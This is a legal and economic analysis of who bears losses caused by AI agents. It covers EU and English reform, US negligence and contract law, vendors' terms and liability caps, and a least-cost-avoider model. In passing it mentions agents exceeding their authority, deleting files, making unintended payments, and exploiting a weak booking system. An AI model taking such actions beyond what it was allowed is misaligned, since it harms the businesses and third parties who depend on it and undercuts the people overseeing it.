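In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to cover losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. The proposal would have covered fault-based claims by any kind of victim, including businesses, for any kind of damage that national law recognised. Claimants would still have had to show that someone was at fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025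 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate on 22 October about bringing back AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called their withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wanted a liability act that also covered AI testing and development, and compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

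Kokalari's argument is stronger on prevention than on compensation, because the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but doesn't give victims a claim for damages. Van Sparrentak's comparison is also incomplete, since the new Product Liability Directive already covers software that burns down a house. The disagreement matters most for businesses and for people with financial losses, who can still sue under national law but without the help with evidence that the withdrawn proposal would have offered.

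### English law before any reform

Strict liability in England comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old European rules. The Act typically covers AI only inside a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. It covers a faulty robot lawnmower but not most standalone software.

Outside that regime, a claimant without a contract usually has to prove fault, and can be worse off if an agent rather than an employee caused the harm. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised that person well. Nobody is vicariously liable for an AI, because an AI can't commit a legal wrong of its own. So a retailer pays if its clerk carelessly causes an injury, but if an agent makes the same mistake, the claimant has to find a careless decision by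 the retailer, a supplier or one of their staff, such as setting the agent's permissions too broadly.

Financial loss is harder still to recover in negligence. English courts generally compensate it only when there is a special reason, such as a professional's responsibility to a client. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* lists the main routes to recovery as professional negligence, negligent misstatement and defamation. An accountant who relies on an agent's wrong figures might owe a client compensation, but a supplier who merely loses business because someone else's agent malfunctioned would usually recover nothing.

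On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed extending strict liability to software and AI. Its plan resembles the EU's in several respects. *Product liability* proposes that consumers could claim for destroyed or corrupted data and for damage to property used both privately and for work. Courts could presume a defect, subject to rebuttal, where the evidence poses exceptional difficulty. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the final report is due late that year.

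### Negligence and product claims in the United States

American liability law comes mainly from the states. Under California's basic rule, as the California Legislature (2025) summarises it, everyone is responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A claimant would ask what a careful company would have done with a similar agent. Official guidance on narrow permissions, or a supplier's warning that the company ignored, could help show that the company fell short.

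Under the economic loss rule, most states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. The idea is that businesses can deal with such losses in their contracts, and that a single error could otherwise create claims from an unlimited number of people. This reasoning is easier to apply to the retailer, which had a chance to negotiate with its vendor, than to a third party who never did.

Product liability is an alternative for injuries, but American courts have traditionally reserved it for tangible goods. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the app was defective. The distinction may suit agents better than chatbots,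 because a vendor can hardly describe the harm as an expression of ideas when an agent deletes files or unlocks a door.

### Orders and payments that nobody intended

If the retailer's purchasing agent ordered 5,000 umbrellas instead of 500 and the supplier's system accepted, the retailer would probably have to pay for them and then try to recover whatever it could from the agent's vendor. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

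The drafters finished the act in 1999, when most such programs followed fixed instructions. They foresaw that AI might let programs act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. Section 14 establishes only that a contract can form this way, so the retailer could still argue that the supplier must have noticed the mistake.

A Singapore case shows how difficult it can be to argue that an automated contract is void for mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange caused automated systems to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and made this argument, but Singapore's highest court rejected it. Computer programs have no knowledge of their own, so the court examined what the programmer knew or believed when he wrote the software, and found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's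 error. This approach works for software that follows fixed rules, but the programmer of an agent that decides its own steps may never have thought about prices.

UETA protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's electronic agent. If the system gave her no chance to correct the mistake, she can cancel the transaction, provided she gives prompt notice, follows reasonable instructions about returning what she received, and has taken no benefit from it. The company can't remove this right by contract, but the right doesn't cover mistakes made by a person's own agent.

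Payments from a bank account follow different rules. US federal law limits a consumer's losses from an unauthorised electronic transfer, often to $50 if she reports a lost card or password quickly. But the protection doesn't normally cover transfers by someone she gave access to. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their credentials would bear the resulting losses.

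When an agent makes a payment by mistake, the bank has a good case for refusing a refund. The customer made the payment herself if the agent is only a tool, and if a court treats it like a person, she gave that person her password. The bank's case is less clear when a hijacker took control of the agent and made the payment, because the customer never gave him access. EU banks must also normally refund unauthorised payments, unless the customer was grossly negligent with her credentials. Courts may have to decide whether giving them to an agent counts as gross negligence.

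### Why "the AI acted alone" fails as a defence

In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal rejected the airline's attempt to blame its chatbot. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that the customer did not have to check one part of the site against another. The decision does not bind other courts.

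A regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result later the same month. A business information service's software had matched a notice to the wrong company, and the service reported that this company faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets. The service said the process was fully automatic, but the court held it responsible because it had chosen to use the software and publish the results.

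Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through the bill AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to both buyers and vendors. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail".

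AB 316 may be less powerful than that. The law firm Baker Botts describes its prohibition as narrow, and the text supports this reading. The law creates no new liability, so the claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that someone else was partly at fault, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A vendor barred from arguing that the agent acted by itself can therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did, which in practice may be nearly the same defense. But that defense will get harder to make. After the Australian gym case, for example, a vendor could hardly claim that nobody imagined an agent exploiting a weak booking system.

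Data protection authorities have an even simpler reason to reject the defence. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the responsible party, or controller, is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A retailer that lets an agent handle customer records has made that decision, which includes letting the agent choose its own steps. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office likewise said in its January 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy.

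Arguing that the agent acted autonomously could make the retailer's position worse. A controller must be able to show that it used personal data for a definite purpose, took no more than it needed and kept the data secure. If the retailer says it could not predict what its agent would do with customers' records, it comes close to admitting that it can't show any of this. The retailer must also compensate people for damage caused by breaking these rules unless it proves it was not in any way responsible.

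An organisation has more room to defend itself when an attacker caused the harm. In its 2023 ruling on a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the data controller has to prove that its precautions were appropriate, and a person's well-founded fear that criminals will misuse her data can count as damage.

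### What a contract can change

Contracts matter most for losses between businesses. Courts usually enforce disclaimers and liability caps in those cases, though many refuse to protect a party from its own fraud or deliberate wrongdoing. English law prohibits a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and allows it to exclude liability for other negligence only if the term is reasonable or, for consumers, fair. American courts generally disregard a product seller's disclaimer when a new product injures someone, but most states enforce some consumer waivers of ordinary negligence, such as those gyms ask members to sign. A contract between two companies can't remove any claim a third party has, because the third party didn't agree to it.

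| Loss | What the law assigns whatever the contract says | What the parties may allocate |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | The manufacturer is liable for defective software in the EU. In England, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence causes. In the US, a seller's disclaimer generally fails when a new product injures someone. | How the companies in the chain share the cost; in most US states, some consumer waivers of ordinary negligence |
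| A consumer's belongings | The manufacturer is liable in the EU. In England, strict liability applies mainly to physical products. | Shares between companies; outside the EU, some limits on the consumer's claim if the terms are fair |
| A person's private files | The manufacturer is liable in the EU for destruction or corruption. England and the US have no general equivalent. | Shares between companies; outside the EU, much depends on the terms of service |
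| Leaks of personal data | Under the GDPR, the controller owes compensation if it broke the rules and can't show that it was not responsible. | Which company reimburses the controller |
| The buyer's own business losses | Very little, apart from fraud and deliberate wrongdoing | Almost everything, through warranties, indemnities and caps |
| A third party's purely financial loss | Often nothing, with exceptions such as defamation | Whether a company promises to cover such claims; the third party's own rights stay the same |
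| Orders the agent's user did not intend | The user is usually bound. Under UETA, an individual can cancel her own slip in dealing with a company's agent. | Order limits, approval rules and who bears the cost of a mistake |
| Unauthorised payments from a consumer's account | The bank bears most of the loss, unless the customer gave the payer access (US) or was grossly negligent (EU). | Whether the agent's vendor reimburses the customer; businesses can agree more of the terms with their bank |

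## What vendors' standard terms leave with the buyer

The law leaves most business losses to the contract, and few buyers write their own contracts. The retailer probably accepted terms that its vendor had published online, just as the vendor accepted the model provider's. Under these agreements, the customer typically owns what the AI produces and is responsible for what it does. The provider typically defends business customers against some copyright claims and caps its liability for most other losses at about a year's fees.

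### Which terms apply

AI companies publish separate terms for consumers and businesses, and which apply depends more on the product than on the person. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover individual subscriptions to Claude. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* cover anyone who connects other software to Claude with an API key. A hobbyist who runs OpenClaw with an Anthropic key therefore comes under the commercial terms, although Anthropic doesn't intend the services they cover for consumers.

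The "customer" in a model provider's terms is usually the vendor that builds an agent on the model. The retailer is the customer only if it built its own agent or subscribed directly. If a fault in the model causes the wrong refunds, the retailer would normally claim against the vendor under one agreement, and the vendor would claim against the model provider under another, with a separate cap. If the vendor promised the retailer more than the model provider promised the vendor, the vendor must cover the difference.

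OpenAI's supplementary *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, apply to both consumers and businesses and override a customer's main agreement where the two conflict. The date of a vendor's terms also matters, because Anthropic, for example, can change its commercial terms by posting new ones 30 days in advance.

### Outputs, actions and the duty to check

Older terms for AI products deal mainly with outputs, the text or code that a model generates. Agents also act on a user's behalf, for example by manipulating software or interacting with other systems. Anthropic's consumer terms label what Claude does in this way separately, as "Actions", and make the user responsible for all of them.

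Anthropic's commercial terms define outputs as responses that its services generate, but they don't define actions. When an agent runs through the API, the model may respond with an instruction to refund $80, which the vendor's software then carries out. The instruction is probably an output, but the refund is harder to classify. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account, but that could mean only its account with Anthropic and not what happens afterwards in the retailer's payment system.

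OpenAI's service terms deal with agents more directly, and impose security requirements on the buyer as duties owed to the vendor. In the section on "dots" and other agentic features, users decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent and are responsible for its actions. They must also set suitable limits, review what the agent does and supervise it in proportion to the possible consequences. If it buys something, they are responsible for the transaction and must raise any error promptly with the bank or payment company.

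In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, and otherwise supplied them "as is". That promise could help a buyer if a documented safeguard failed, for example if an agent described as always asking before paying sometimes paid without asking. Anthropic's commercial terms contain no similar promise.

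The customer also has to check the AI's work. Anthropic's business customers must evaluate whether outputs suit their purpose, with human review where appropriate, before they use or share them. This is easy with a draft email, but a refund agent may act on an output within a second, so somebody would have to build in a pause for the check. Anthropic tells consumers not to rely on actions without independently confirming their accuracy, but an agent may already have deleted files by the time the user can confirm what it did.

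### Indemnities in both directions

The indemnity in OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms covers claims that the customer infringed someone's intellectual property, for instance by publishing text that closely resembles a copyrighted book. It doesn't cover wrong payments, deleted records or a break-in at another company.

Even the intellectual property cover has wide exceptions. OpenAI won't pay for a claim over an output if the customer or its users disabled, ignored or did not use a relevant citation, filtering or safety feature. A vendor that turns off a filter because it blocks too many legitimate requests could therefore lose its protection. OpenAI also excludes outputs that the customer has modified or combined with other companies' products. Anthropic has a similar exception for claims that arise from combining its service with outside technology, and connecting an agent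 to a retailer's order system is such a combination.

The customer gives an indemnity in return. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, this covers third-party claims related to the customer's content, its misuse of the service, or any application it builds with OpenAI's models. If the vendor had built the retailer's agent on one of these models, and the man who received someone else's parcels sued OpenAI, the vendor, as OpenAI's customer, would have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. There would be no upper limit, because the agreement's liability cap doesn't apply to indemnities.

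Anthropic asks business customers for a somewhat narrower indemnity. It covers claims related to the data they supply or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of the agreement or violation of the law. A lawyer could still argue that almost any claim over an agent's mistake is "related to" the data the agent was working from. Consumers give Anthropic a much broader indemnity, which covers losses from any use of the service or of Claude's actions.

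### Fourteen documents from nine coding tools

The same allocation appears across the market for coding tools. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 documents from nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, GitHub and Cursor, as of 12 February 2026. Two researchers independently read the documents and coded the clauses under four headings: ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data, and signs that the drafters expected automated or delegated use. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

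All nine providers left users responsible for validating what the tools produce, however much of the work an agent did alone. A programmer who approves every line has the same responsibility as one who lets an agent work overnight, because the terms treat whatever the agent does as an extension of its user's intent. Treude considers this reasonable for a tool that suggests the next few lines of code, but doubts that it suits agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

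The providers differed more on who pays if someone sues. Replit's users had to cover any loss Replit suffered from their use of its platform. Cursor's users had to indemnify it only for unauthorised use, violations of the law or of other people's rights, and content they submitted. JetBrains asked users to cover claims related to their inputs and outputs. Treude also found that these duties rarely appear in the product, so a developer may see them only once, when opening an account.

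The study is a better guide to what individual developers accept than to what a large company gets. For Anthropic, Treude used the consumer terms rather than the commercial ones, and the only Amazon document was a 2023 service-level agreement. Some of the wording has also changed. GitHub replaced its Copilot terms with a general set for generative AI on 5 March 2026, according to a summary of licensing changes from its owner, Microsoft (2026).

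### Other vendors' terms for agents

Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running software, disclaims more liability than OpenAI or Anthropic. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* quotes a clause in which Docker refuses liability for anything an AI agent does or fails to do, whether or not the action was authorised or foreseeable. The customer must also defend Docker if a third party sues over it. Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, appears to accept more liability. By PromptArmor's reading, Splunk remains liable for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence or misconduct. Its customers must review and approve what the AI does, and must indemnify Splunk for claims caused by their misconfiguration or lack of oversight.

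PromptArmor sells alerts about changes of this kind, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming. Even so, if a defect in the agent itself sends out the wrong refunds, a buyer has room for a claim under terms like Splunk's and almost none under terms like Docker's.

Google Cloud has extended existing restrictions on the use of its cloud services to AI agents. Customers may not use agents for high-risk activities or emergency calls, or to mine cryptocurrency without approval, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms. A customer whose agent does any of these things could be in breach of its contract with Google as well as liable to anyone harmed.

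Microsoft has revised its AI terms repeatedly in 2026, most recently on 15 November, when it clarified customers' responsible-use duties, according to its *Summary of Changes* (2026). Microsoft doesn't announce every change. The licensing consultancy SAMexpert noticed that the June update removed the label marking Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, as covered by its promise to defend customers against copyright claims. A company that chose Copilot Studio partly for that promise would need to check whether it still applies. The same update extended Microsoft's code of conduct to every model customers run on its Foundry platform, including other companies' models.

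### What a liability cap is worth

If a buyer pays $100,000 a year for an agent and the vendor's liability is capped at the annual fee, a $5 million loss caused by the agent leaves the buyer to bear at least $4.9 million, even if the vendor is entirely at fault. The cap would have to be 50 times the annual fee to cover the whole loss.

The buyer may recover less than 2% of its loss, because OpenAI and Anthropic both base their business liability caps on what the customer paid in the previous twelve months rather than on the annual price. If the agent fails three months into the contract, a buyer who pays monthly has paid only $25,000, which is 0.5% of the loss. Caps for new features can be even lower.

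| Terms | Most the provider will pay | Stated exceptions to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | The customer's payments over the past 12 months | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities |
| OpenAI, business, beta services (May 2025 version) | Nothing | None |
| Anthropic, business | The customer's fees over the past 12 months | Indemnities |
| Anthropic, business, beta services | $1,000 or the past 12 months' fees, whichever is less | None, and Anthropic owes no indemnity |
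| Anthropic, consumer | $100 or the past six months' fees, whichever is more | None, beyond what the law requires |

The beta rows matter because companies often release new agent features as previews. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a business that spends $100,000 a year and tries a beta agent could recover at most $1,000 if the agent goes wrong. A consumer who pays $20 a month for Claude could recover up to $120. OpenAI caps consumer claims at the past twelve months' payments or $100, according to ConductAtlas.

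Most agreements also exclude whole categories of loss, which matters more when the loss is small. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude indirect damages, including lost profits, revenue and data. Suppose a vendor has the same exclusion and its agent wipes the retailer's order records. The retailer spends $40,000 rebuilding them and loses $300,000 in sales. The lost sales are excluded before the cap applies, so the retailer can claim at most $40,000, and the vendor may argue that the rebuilding cost is also an excluded loss of data.

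As an exception, OpenAI's May 2025 agreement let customers claim lost profits and other indirect damages if OpenAI broke its promises about the security of its services. The overall cap still applied to these claims, so a customer could recover no more than a year's payments.

### When a cap fails

Some liability caps have exceptions. OpenAI's business cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) shows that OpenAI kept these exceptions in its January 2026 version. Under California law, gross negligence means a lack of even slight care, or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. One batch of wrong refunds would rarely qualify. A vendor that knew its agent was deleting customers' records and left it running for weeks would find it much harder to argue that the cap applies.

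The liability cap in Anthropic's commercial terms has no exception for gross negligence, but it applies only as far as the law permits. Irish law governs the terms for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and California law governs them for customers elsewhere. In *New England Country Foods v VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, but it allowed companies to limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. California courts also generally refuse to enforce a complete release from liability for gross negligence, though it is less settled whether two companies can cap the damages for it.

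Few public rulings will clarify how these clauses apply to agents, because OpenAI and Anthropic both send disputes with business customers to arbitration, which is usually private.

### Terms for visiting agents

An agent also uses other companies' websites, and their owners have begun to set conditions for agents. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* apply to any software that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously for someone. An agent must identify itself at all times, label all its traffic and answer truthfully if asked whether it is human. The bank can block any agent it chooses. Anyone who uses an agent on the bank's systems, or enables someone else to, is responsible if the agent misinterprets instructions, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. The word "enable" is broad enough that the bank could try to hold the agent's vendor responsible as well as the bank's own customer.

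A vendor whose agent collects other people's account data must also cover JPMorgan's losses from that access, including losses from a later data breach at any company the vendor shared the data with. The vendor's own agreement with the account holder doesn't change this.

PromptArmor objects that nobody can guarantee a language model will always answer truthfully when asked if it is human. That is a fair criticism of the duty to answer, but labelling is easier because ordinary software around the model can attach the same label to every request. However, a label has limited legal value. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

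JPMorgan Chase treats use of its website as agreement to these terms. American courts generally ask whether the user had reasonable notice of the terms and did something to accept them. A person who sent an agent to the site without visiting it herself could argue that she had no notice. The bank might reply that her agent accepted for her, since most states allow software to form contracts. Its case would be stronger against an existing customer whose account agreement refers to the same terms.

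The terms don't reduce the bank's legal duties to its clients, so the federal limits on a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers still apply. It is less clear who has to fix the mistake when a customer authorises an agent to shop and it buys the wrong thing. JPMorgan's own head of merchant services, Mike Lozanoff, said so in an interview, TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues* reports. The bank's terms cover dealings with its own systems, but a card purchase also involves a shop and a card network, each with its own rules.

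If the retailer's purchasing agent exceeds its authority on the bank's website, the bank's terms make the retailer responsible for the error. The retailer may be unable to recover the cost from the vendor, whose terms disclaim responsibility for what the agent does.

### Why vendors write terms this way

One reason for these terms, besides vendors' wish to avoid paying, is that agents are unpredictable. Anthropic tells consumers that language models are still improving in reliability and safety, and that actions may not work as the user intended. A company will struggle to include the cost of failures in its price if it can't predict how often or how badly its product will fail.

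Another reason vendors leave risk with buyers is that buyers control the agent's permissions. OpenAI's service terms begin the section on agents with the user's power to decide what an agent can access. If the retailer gives its agent unlimited authority to issue refunds, the model provider can do little about it and may not know. This is a good reason to hold buyers responsible for the permissions they grant, but a weaker one when the provider changes the model and the same permissions become dangerous.

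Price is another reason vendors cap their liability. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, so one $5 million loss would use up a year's revenue from more than 20,000 subscribers. Anthropic tells consumers that it would not offer the service on these terms without the limits on its liability. Without a cap, the retailer might have to pay far more for its agent, or the vendor might refuse to let the agent issue refunds.

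These arguments don't show that buyers can do the checking the terms require. Treude notes that validation gets harder as automation increases, and users of Claude Code already approve the great majority of permission prompts. A duty to review an agent's actions may decide who pays when something goes wrong without making anyone review those actions more carefully.

The cap also gives the vendor less reason to prevent the loss. Suppose a $500,000 safeguard would prevent the $5 million loss. If only one customer is at risk, the safeguard saves the vendor at most $100,000 in damages. The vendor may still build it to protect its reputation, or because the same fault could affect many customers.

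Vendors' terms also don't protect them from regulators or injured third parties, who never accepted those terms. Microsoft warned investors in its 2024 annual report that failures of its AI systems could lead to regulatory action and legal liability.

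## Working out which party should carry a risk

A contract that moves a loss from one company to another can also change how likely the loss is, because a company will normally pay for a safeguard only if it expects to save more than the safeguard costs. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on software that makes decisions very quickly and in ways people can't interpret. Liability therefore has to influence the companies that build, sell and use the agent.

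### The least-cost avoider

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes the economic goal in dealing with accidents as minimizing the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. This can mean accepting some accidents. The retailer could stop every wrong refund by having its staff check each one, but then it would gain little from having an agent. In accident cases, the goal suggests putting the loss on the party that can avoid it at the lowest cost. Economists call that party the least-cost avoider or the "cheapest cost avoider", a phrase associated with Guido Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*.

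When nobody knows who the least-cost avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the loss on the party that can most easily find it and pay it to act. In the retailer's supply chain this is often the vendor, because it has contracts with both the retailer and the model provider, which usually have no contract with each other.

Under the American judge Learned Hand's test for negligence, a court compares the cost of a precaution with the harm from an accident multiplied by its probability. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of a Yale Law Journal article, propose that the court instead ask which party was in the best position to make that comparison and act on it. Their test suits AI agents because a judge will struggle to say how much testing a model needed. Under it, being able to take a precaution easily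 isn't enough to make someone the right party. The retailer could switch off a faulty tool in seconds, but only if it knew about the fault.

Accidents depend on how much of a risky activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. Shavell (1980) uses the example of taxis in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Even careful drivers hit some pedestrians, but under a negligence rule they don't pay for those accidents. Fares are therefore too low, and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, the fare includes the cost of the accidents that remain. Similarly, if a vendor tests its agent carefully and owes strangers nothing for the agent's remaining mistakes, the price won't include the cost of those mistakes, and buyers will give agents too much work.

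### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that the retailer's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing the retailer a $5 million loss. An automatic check on large batches of refunds would cut that chance to 0.5%, reducing the expected loss by $75,000 a year (1.5% of $5 million). The vendor could provide the check for $40,000 a year, while the retailer would have to build it from outside the software for $120,000 a year.

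| Who provides the check | Yearly cost of the check | Expected yearly loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Vendor | $40,000 | $25,000 | $65,000 |
| Retailer | $120,000 | $25,000 | $145,000 |

The vendor is the least-cost avoider. But if its contract caps its liability at $100,000, the check saves it only $1,500 a year (1.5% of $100,000). The retailer bears the other $4.9 million of the loss, so the check would save it $73,500 a year, less than the $120,000 it would have to spend to build the check itself. Neither company builds the check, and together they are $35,000 a year worse off than if the vendor had built it.

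The vendor and the retailer could solve this by agreeing on a higher price. The vendor needs at least $38,500 more a year to cover the cost it wouldn't recover through lower liability, and the retailer would pay up to $73,500 more. Any increase between those figures makes both better off. At $50,000, the vendor gains $11,500 a year and the retailer gains $23,500.

The retailer and the vendor could also raise the vendor's liability cap. If the cap is above about $2.67 million, the check saves the vendor more than $40,000 a year, so the vendor has enough reason to build it. The vendor would want about $51,000 more a year to cover the check and its higher liability, but the retailer would still gain.

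The vendor might also build the check without any change to the contract if it has enough customers. If a single build protects all of them and each faces the same risk, each customer adds $1,500 to what the vendor saves. Twenty-seven customers are enough, because the vendor then saves $40,500. But a low cap makes only cheap safeguards worthwhile for the vendor. With 27 customers, the check prevents about $2 million in expected losses a year, yet the vendor would not build it if it cost $50,000.

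### Unknown odds and simultaneous failures

The companies can decide who should build the check without agreeing on the probability of a disaster. Nobody can know that the chance is exactly 2%, especially if the agent's model changes every few months. The vendor's version is cheaper, so the vendor should build the check as long as both versions work equally well.

The probability does affect whether anyone should build the check. The vendor's version is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly risk by more than 0.8 percentage points. The retailer's version would have to lower it by more than 2.4 points, which exceeds the whole 2% risk. But if the true risk were 5% and the check still removed three quarters of it, the expected saving would be $187,500 a year, and the retailer should build the check if the vendor wouldn't.

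The example with 27 customers also treats their losses as separate accidents. A bad model update could hit all 27 on the same day and cause $135 million in losses. With the $100,000 cap, the vendor would owe $2.7 million in total. With a cap of $2.67 million per customer, it would owe about $72 million, which could easily bankrupt it. The average yearly loss is the same whether customers fail together or separately, but a vendor that can afford one large claim may not be able to afford 27 at once.

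### Vendors that cannot pay and buyers that cannot check

A high cap has little effect on a poor vendor. If the vendor in the example has only $1 million, it can't lose more than that, so building the check would save it at most $15,000 a year and it won't do so. Raising the cap from $1 million to $5 million wouldn't change this. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compares liability with safety regulation, considering both the injurer's inability to pay and the chance that the injurer will never face a lawsuit. An earlier version of Kolt's article, *Governing AI Agents* (2025), proposes that courts and legislators consider both who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. For high-risk agents, *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests making vendors buy insurance or post a bond before they can be certified.

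The deal over price has a different weakness, because the vendor could take the extra $50,000 and never build the check. The retailer probably wouldn't notice for years, since even without the check the loss has only a 2% chance of happening in any given year. Shavell's 1980 article describes the same problem with restaurants. Diners may know how common food poisoning is but not which kitchens are clean. They won't pay more for a clean one, so no restaurant has a reason to spend money on hygiene. Shavell adds in a footnote that customers who realise this might insist on a guarantee, which would make the seller bear the loss.

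De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find something similar in a mathematical model. A professional asks an AI whether to go ahead with a risky activity and can pay to check its answer. The developer can pay to make the AI more accurate, but the professional can't see whether it has. If only the professional is liable for harm to others, the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it can't charge more for an improvement customers can't see. This result is probably too stark, since reputation and independent testing give developers some reason to improve in practice, but it supports Shavell's case for a guarantee.

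A higher cap therefore has an advantage over a higher price. The retailer doesn't need to confirm that the vendor built the check, because a vendor that skips it takes on most of the extra risk itself. This assumes that companies respond to liability by improving security. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that they may instead hire lawyers rather than safety engineers, and hide investigation findings so that nobody can use them as evidence of negligence. Cyber insurance shows signs of this, and a large enough liability could make the problem worse.

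### Losses that fall on strangers

Suppose that $3 million of the $5 million loss falls on third parties who have no legal claim, for example because their losses are purely financial. The vendor and the retailer then have only $2 million at stake between them. The check would save them a combined $30,000 a year but cost $40,000, so they would sensibly leave it out even if they negotiated perfectly and each knew everything about the other's security. The check would still be worth building if everyone's losses were counted.

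The two companies can't fix this through a cap or price alone. In theory the strangers could pay the vendor to build the check, but the man who receives someone else's parcels can't negotiate with a vendor he has never heard of. The companies will take his losses into account only if a law makes them, or if one of them has another reason to protect him, such as its reputation.

### The case for vendor liability

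The best argument for making vendors pay is that they control the product. An article on Lawfare, a legal website, points out that developers choose the training data, the design and the safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety across their customers through the price. A vendor that finds a fault at one retailer can also fix it for its other customers.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, accepts in principle that buyers would need less protection if they understood the agents on offer, because they could choose safer ones. Herbosch thinks this fails for complex systems, since a developer that can't fully predict how its product will behave can't fully inform anyone else. Herbosch therefore favours strict liability for developers of highly complex applications, reduced where the buyer was careless.

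The person closest to the accident can also be the wrong one to hold liable. In *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, Segal (2026) argues that the doctor, driver or loan officer who used an AI often looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has little control over what went wrong. Segal would concentrate liability on the company that can observe and manage the risk across all users. That would usually protect the retailer's employee who approved a bad refund prepared by the agent.

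In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue argues that manufacturers and deployers should pay for all physical injuries from AI, regardless of fault. Logue treats financial advice differently because markets can fall for everyone at once, and no adviser can control them or insure against them. But Logue would apply strict liability when a financial AI fails to carry out a transaction correctly. A payment to the wrong account is closer to such a failure than to bad advice, so the same reasoning could support vendor liability for many mistakes by office agents.

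Vendor liability also has costs. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability makes people pay twice for cover, through their own health insurance and through higher product prices. This extra cost could outweigh the safety benefit. The objection is serious for physical injuries but weaker for a retailer that has no insurance against wrong refunds.

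Higher prices could also weaken the incentive. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which the model provider becomes liable for accidents. Liability gives companies a reason to spend more on safety but leaves them with less profit to spend. In one case, the provider passes the cost on through higher fees and nobody's investment changes. But passing on costs isn't always a problem. The retailer in the invented example pays more for its agent and is still better off because the vendor builds the check.

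### The case for buyer liability

Buyers know their own business and decide what work to give an agent. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of a securities firm that uses a general-purpose AI model. The firm has a compliance team and knows the rules it must follow, so it is more likely than the model's developer to prevent a breach.

Buyers also decide how often to use the product. Shavell observes that the owner of a power lawn mower has no reason to mow less often if the maker pays for every accident. Similarly, a retailer that pays a flat subscription for an agent and is fully compensated for the losses it causes would have little reason to stop it from handling large refunds.

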